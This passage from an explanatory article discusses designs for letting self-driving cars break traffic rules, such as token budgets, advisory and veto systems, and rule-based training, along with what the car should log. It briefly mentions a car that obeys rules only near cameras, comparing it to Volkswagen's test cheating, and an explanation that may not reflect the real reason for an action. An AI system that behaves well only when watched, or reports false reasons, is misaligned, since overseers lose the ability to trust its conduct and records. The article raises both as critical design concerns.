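Sartor and Wyner also give the car a limited budget for breaking rules. It starts with a number of tokens, and each rule has a penalty. The car may break a rule only if it has enough tokens to cover the penalty. The program then updates two numbers:

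new tokens = tokens − penalty

new willingness = willingness × (1 − penalty / tokens)

Willingness is how likely the car is to break a rule when it has the chance. Suppose a car starts with 12 tokens and a willingness of 0.4, and each violation uses up 3 tokens.

| Violations so far | Tokens left | Share of tokens the next violation costs | Willingness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12 | 3/12 | 0.4 |
| 1 | 9 | 3/9 | 0.3 |
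| 2 | 6 | 3/6 | 0.2 |
| 3 | 3 | 3/3 | 0.1 |
| 4 | 0 | – | 0 |

Under the formula, willingness is always one-thirtieth of the number of tokens left, because both shrink by the same fraction each time. This remains true if the penalties differ.

If willingness is the probability of breaking a rule at each opportunity, the car needs 2.5 opportunities on average to reach its first violation and 10 to get from its second-to-last violation to its last. It would run out of tokens after about 21 opportunities. The printed program never gives tokens back, so a car that met one blocked lane a day would stop breaking rules after about three weeks, even if it later had a good reason to break one.

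The tokens and the exceptions also don't work well together. The program deducts tokens only when the car breaks an obligation, and an exception removes the obligation. If Sartor and Wyner combined the two as printed, a car with any justification could break rules without losing tokens. They describe the system as a proof of concept, and the printed token listing isn't quite ready to run because the line that reads the car's current willingness is disabled.

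### How the tokens compare with the four factors

The four factors that a human driver weighs appear in the Swansea program only in a very simple form.

| Factor | What the program uses | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Fine | A penalty in tokens | Money, and who pays it |
| Chance of getting caught | Nothing, because the car pays for every violation | Cameras, patrols and violations that nobody sees |
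| Chance of an accident | Whether the car sees somebody it might hit | Distance, speed, hidden people and how bad a crash would be |
| Time saved | Whether the car is in a hurry | The length of the delay |

The accident check matters most at the blocked lane. If the car sees a road user it might hit, it keeps to the rules that would prevent the collision. If it sees nobody, it can be more flexible, but a truck can hide a pedestrian who is about to step out. Sartor and Wyner assume that the sensors are reliable, but even a perfect camera would miss that pedestrian.

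The program treats time just as crudely. When the car is in a hurry, the program makes the same decision about breaking a rule whether that would save three seconds or three minutes. A human driver would probably care more about the length of the wait than about anything except safety.

Sartor and Wyner also leave liability aside, so a penalty in tokens has no effect on a company until somebody decides what the tokens stand for. Running out would be a disaster for the company if they stood for its fleet's permit, but it wouldn't matter if the operator could reset them every night.

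### Should the car know its chances of being caught?

Sartor and Wyner write that a car loses points after each confirmed violation, but their program deducts them as soon as the car decides to break the rule, so the car behaves as if detection were certain.

An engineer could add a detection probability by charging the car the expected penalty:

new tokens = tokens − detection probability × penalty

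Bar-Ilan estimated a 1.1% chance of getting a ticket for running a red light in Fairfax. Multiplying a 3-token penalty by that chance gives an expected penalty of 0.033 tokens, so 12 tokens would be enough for about 360 violations instead of four. Near a working camera, the chance of a penalty is close to 100%, and 12 tokens would again be enough for only about four.

Deducting the full 3 tokens only after a confirmed penalty would also allow about 360 violations on average. But the car wouldn't need to know where the cameras were, so it wouldn't behave better in front of them, as it would with the expected penalty.

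Designers have a strong reason to exclude the probability of detection from a car's decisions. Collenette, Dennis and Fisher (2022), in *Advising Autonomous Cars about the Rules of the Road*, recall the Volkswagen emissions scandal, in which cars behaved differently during tests than in normal use. A driverless car that obeyed rules only near cameras would behave similarly, and investigators could find the instruction in its software. The chance of being caught also has no bearing on whether a violation is right.

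So penalizing the car for every violation may be a better design than it first appears, even if Sartor and Wyner didn't intend it that way. The penalty should then reflect the harm that the violation risks, not the legal fine. Lawmakers may set a fine high because most offenders escape it, and applying the full amount every time would then make the car too cautious.

### Advice, vetoes and training

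Collenette and colleagues put the traffic rules in a separate program from the software that decides what the car does. Their program, RoTRA (short for Rules of the Road Advisor), contains 313 Prolog rules based on the Highway Code. The car sends RoTRA a description of the situation and the action it intends, and RoTRA returns a list of actions marked "must" or "should". For example, if the car's fog lights are still on after the fog clears, the list includes turning them off, marked "must". The car's own software then decides whether to do so.

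Collenette and colleagues tested this with simulated cars on a simple grid. One car obeyed all the advice. Another, which they call "morally bankrupt", obeyed only the "must" rules and otherwise tried to finish as fast as possible. It stopped at red lights, but it stayed in the overtaking lane after passing a slower car and turned right across the path of oncoming traffic. They consider this strictly legal, although RoTRA's "must" rules also included driving with care and consideration. The car had no way to measure either, so it ignored both. A car that treats every "should" as optional can therefore also break the vaguer legal duties.

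RoTRA only provides advice, so it wouldn't settle what to do at the blocked lane. Collenette and colleagues think a sufficiently important ethical reason can override nearly any rule in the Highway Code. Engineers could add a program that follows RoTRA's advice unless such a reason outweighs it. They would need to rank the Code's rules alongside ethical concerns such as preventing injury. A car with this program would move over for an ambulance, but it would probably wait behind the truck, since few people would consider a three-minute delay a strong enough ethical reason to break a rule.

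*Road Traffic Law Adaptive Decision-making for Self-Driving Vehicles* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2022) instead describes a system that rejects any path that would break traffic law. A learned driving program proposes a path, and a second program checks it against traffic law written in formal logic. If the path is illegal, a backup planner generates alternatives, removes any that are unsafe or illegal, and picks the best of the rest. If none is left, the car continues along the last legal path it stored.

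A simulated test of the system included a lane reserved for the 2022 Beijing Winter Olympics. The learned driving program had not been trained on this rule and tried to overtake a slow car by moving left into the reserved lane. The backup planner considered eight paths and steered the car right instead. This design lets engineers add a new law without retraining the driving program.

Sartor and Wyner describe this work as assessing whether a breach might be justified, but the published system has no step for that. It is a good way to build strict compliance. At the blocked lane, it would remove every path across the solid line and leave the car waiting, unless the encoded law contained an exception.

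Engineers can also build the rules into training. In *Competent Autonomous Driving Through Fine-Tuning Vision–Language–Action Models with Symbolic Traffic Rules*, Dagda, Asodia and colleagues (2026) started with a network that had learned to copy expert driving. They then rewarded it for obeying Highway Code rules on safe speed, following distance and giving way, and penalised it for departing from the expert's driving. On simulated driving data that it hadn't trained on, the share of rule checks it passed rose from 92.9% to 97.6%, so failures fell by about two-thirds. The checks covered individual moments, not whole journeys.

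The reward is −1 for breaking a rule and +1 for obeying one, however serious the violation. Driving slightly too fast for the rain counts as much as failing to give way to a pedestrian. The reward also has no exceptions, so the network gets no credit for breaking a rule with good reason. None of the reward's rules covers solid lines, so at the blocked lane the network would have only the expert's example to follow.

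### What the car should record

To judge a violation afterwards, an investigator needs a record of what the car's software had concluded at the time. Collenette and colleagues point out that this record can show whether the car broke a rule because it misread the situation or because it ignored the rule.

Yu, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *No driver, No Regulation?*, distinguish three ways for a car to monitor its own violations. The first uses only what has already happened, so the car may not be able to tell a simple lane change from the start of an illegal overtaking manoeuvre. The second also uses the car's planned path, which shows what it is about to do. The third adds predictions about other road users, which gives the earliest warning but makes the result depend on uncertain forecasts. They choose the second as a compromise.

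For a car that crosses a solid line to pass a truck, a useful record would include:

- the raw sensor data from the whole wait and the manoeuvre
- what the software concluded from the data, such as that the truck was stationary and the oncoming lane was clear
- which rule the car broke, by how much and for how long
- the exception or reason it relied on
- the other paths it considered and their scores
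- the software version and any settings that affected the choice

The planner by Hajieghrary and colleagues logs how far its plan departs from each of its rules ten times a second. In their tests, it relaxed the collision rule, which includes a safety margin, in 2.5% of steps and the route rule in about 17%. The log shows which rules the planner relaxed, but not whether it was right to relax them.

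To determine that, the monitor also needs the exceptions to the rules. *Integrating Legal and Logical Specifications in Perception, Prediction, and Planning* (2025) describes a system by Manas and Paschke that stores each basic rule with layers of exceptions, so it can distinguish justified violations from unjustified ones.

The car should record its reason before it moves, because a program can nearly always generate one afterwards. Investigators also need the raw data, since the software's conclusions may be wrong or, as in the Volkswagen case, designed to mislead. California's requirement to keep data from the 30 seconds before a collision wouldn't be enough, because it doesn't apply if nobody crashes. It would also miss most of a three-minute wait, and the wait is the main justification for crossing the line.

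The network trained by Dagda and colleagues produces a written explanation as well as steering and throttle commands, but these come from separate outputs. The explanation can therefore sound sensible without being the reason for the action. To check an explanation that the car crossed the line because of a truck, engineers could replay the recorded scene in simulation without the truck. If the car still crosses the line, the truck wasn't the reason.
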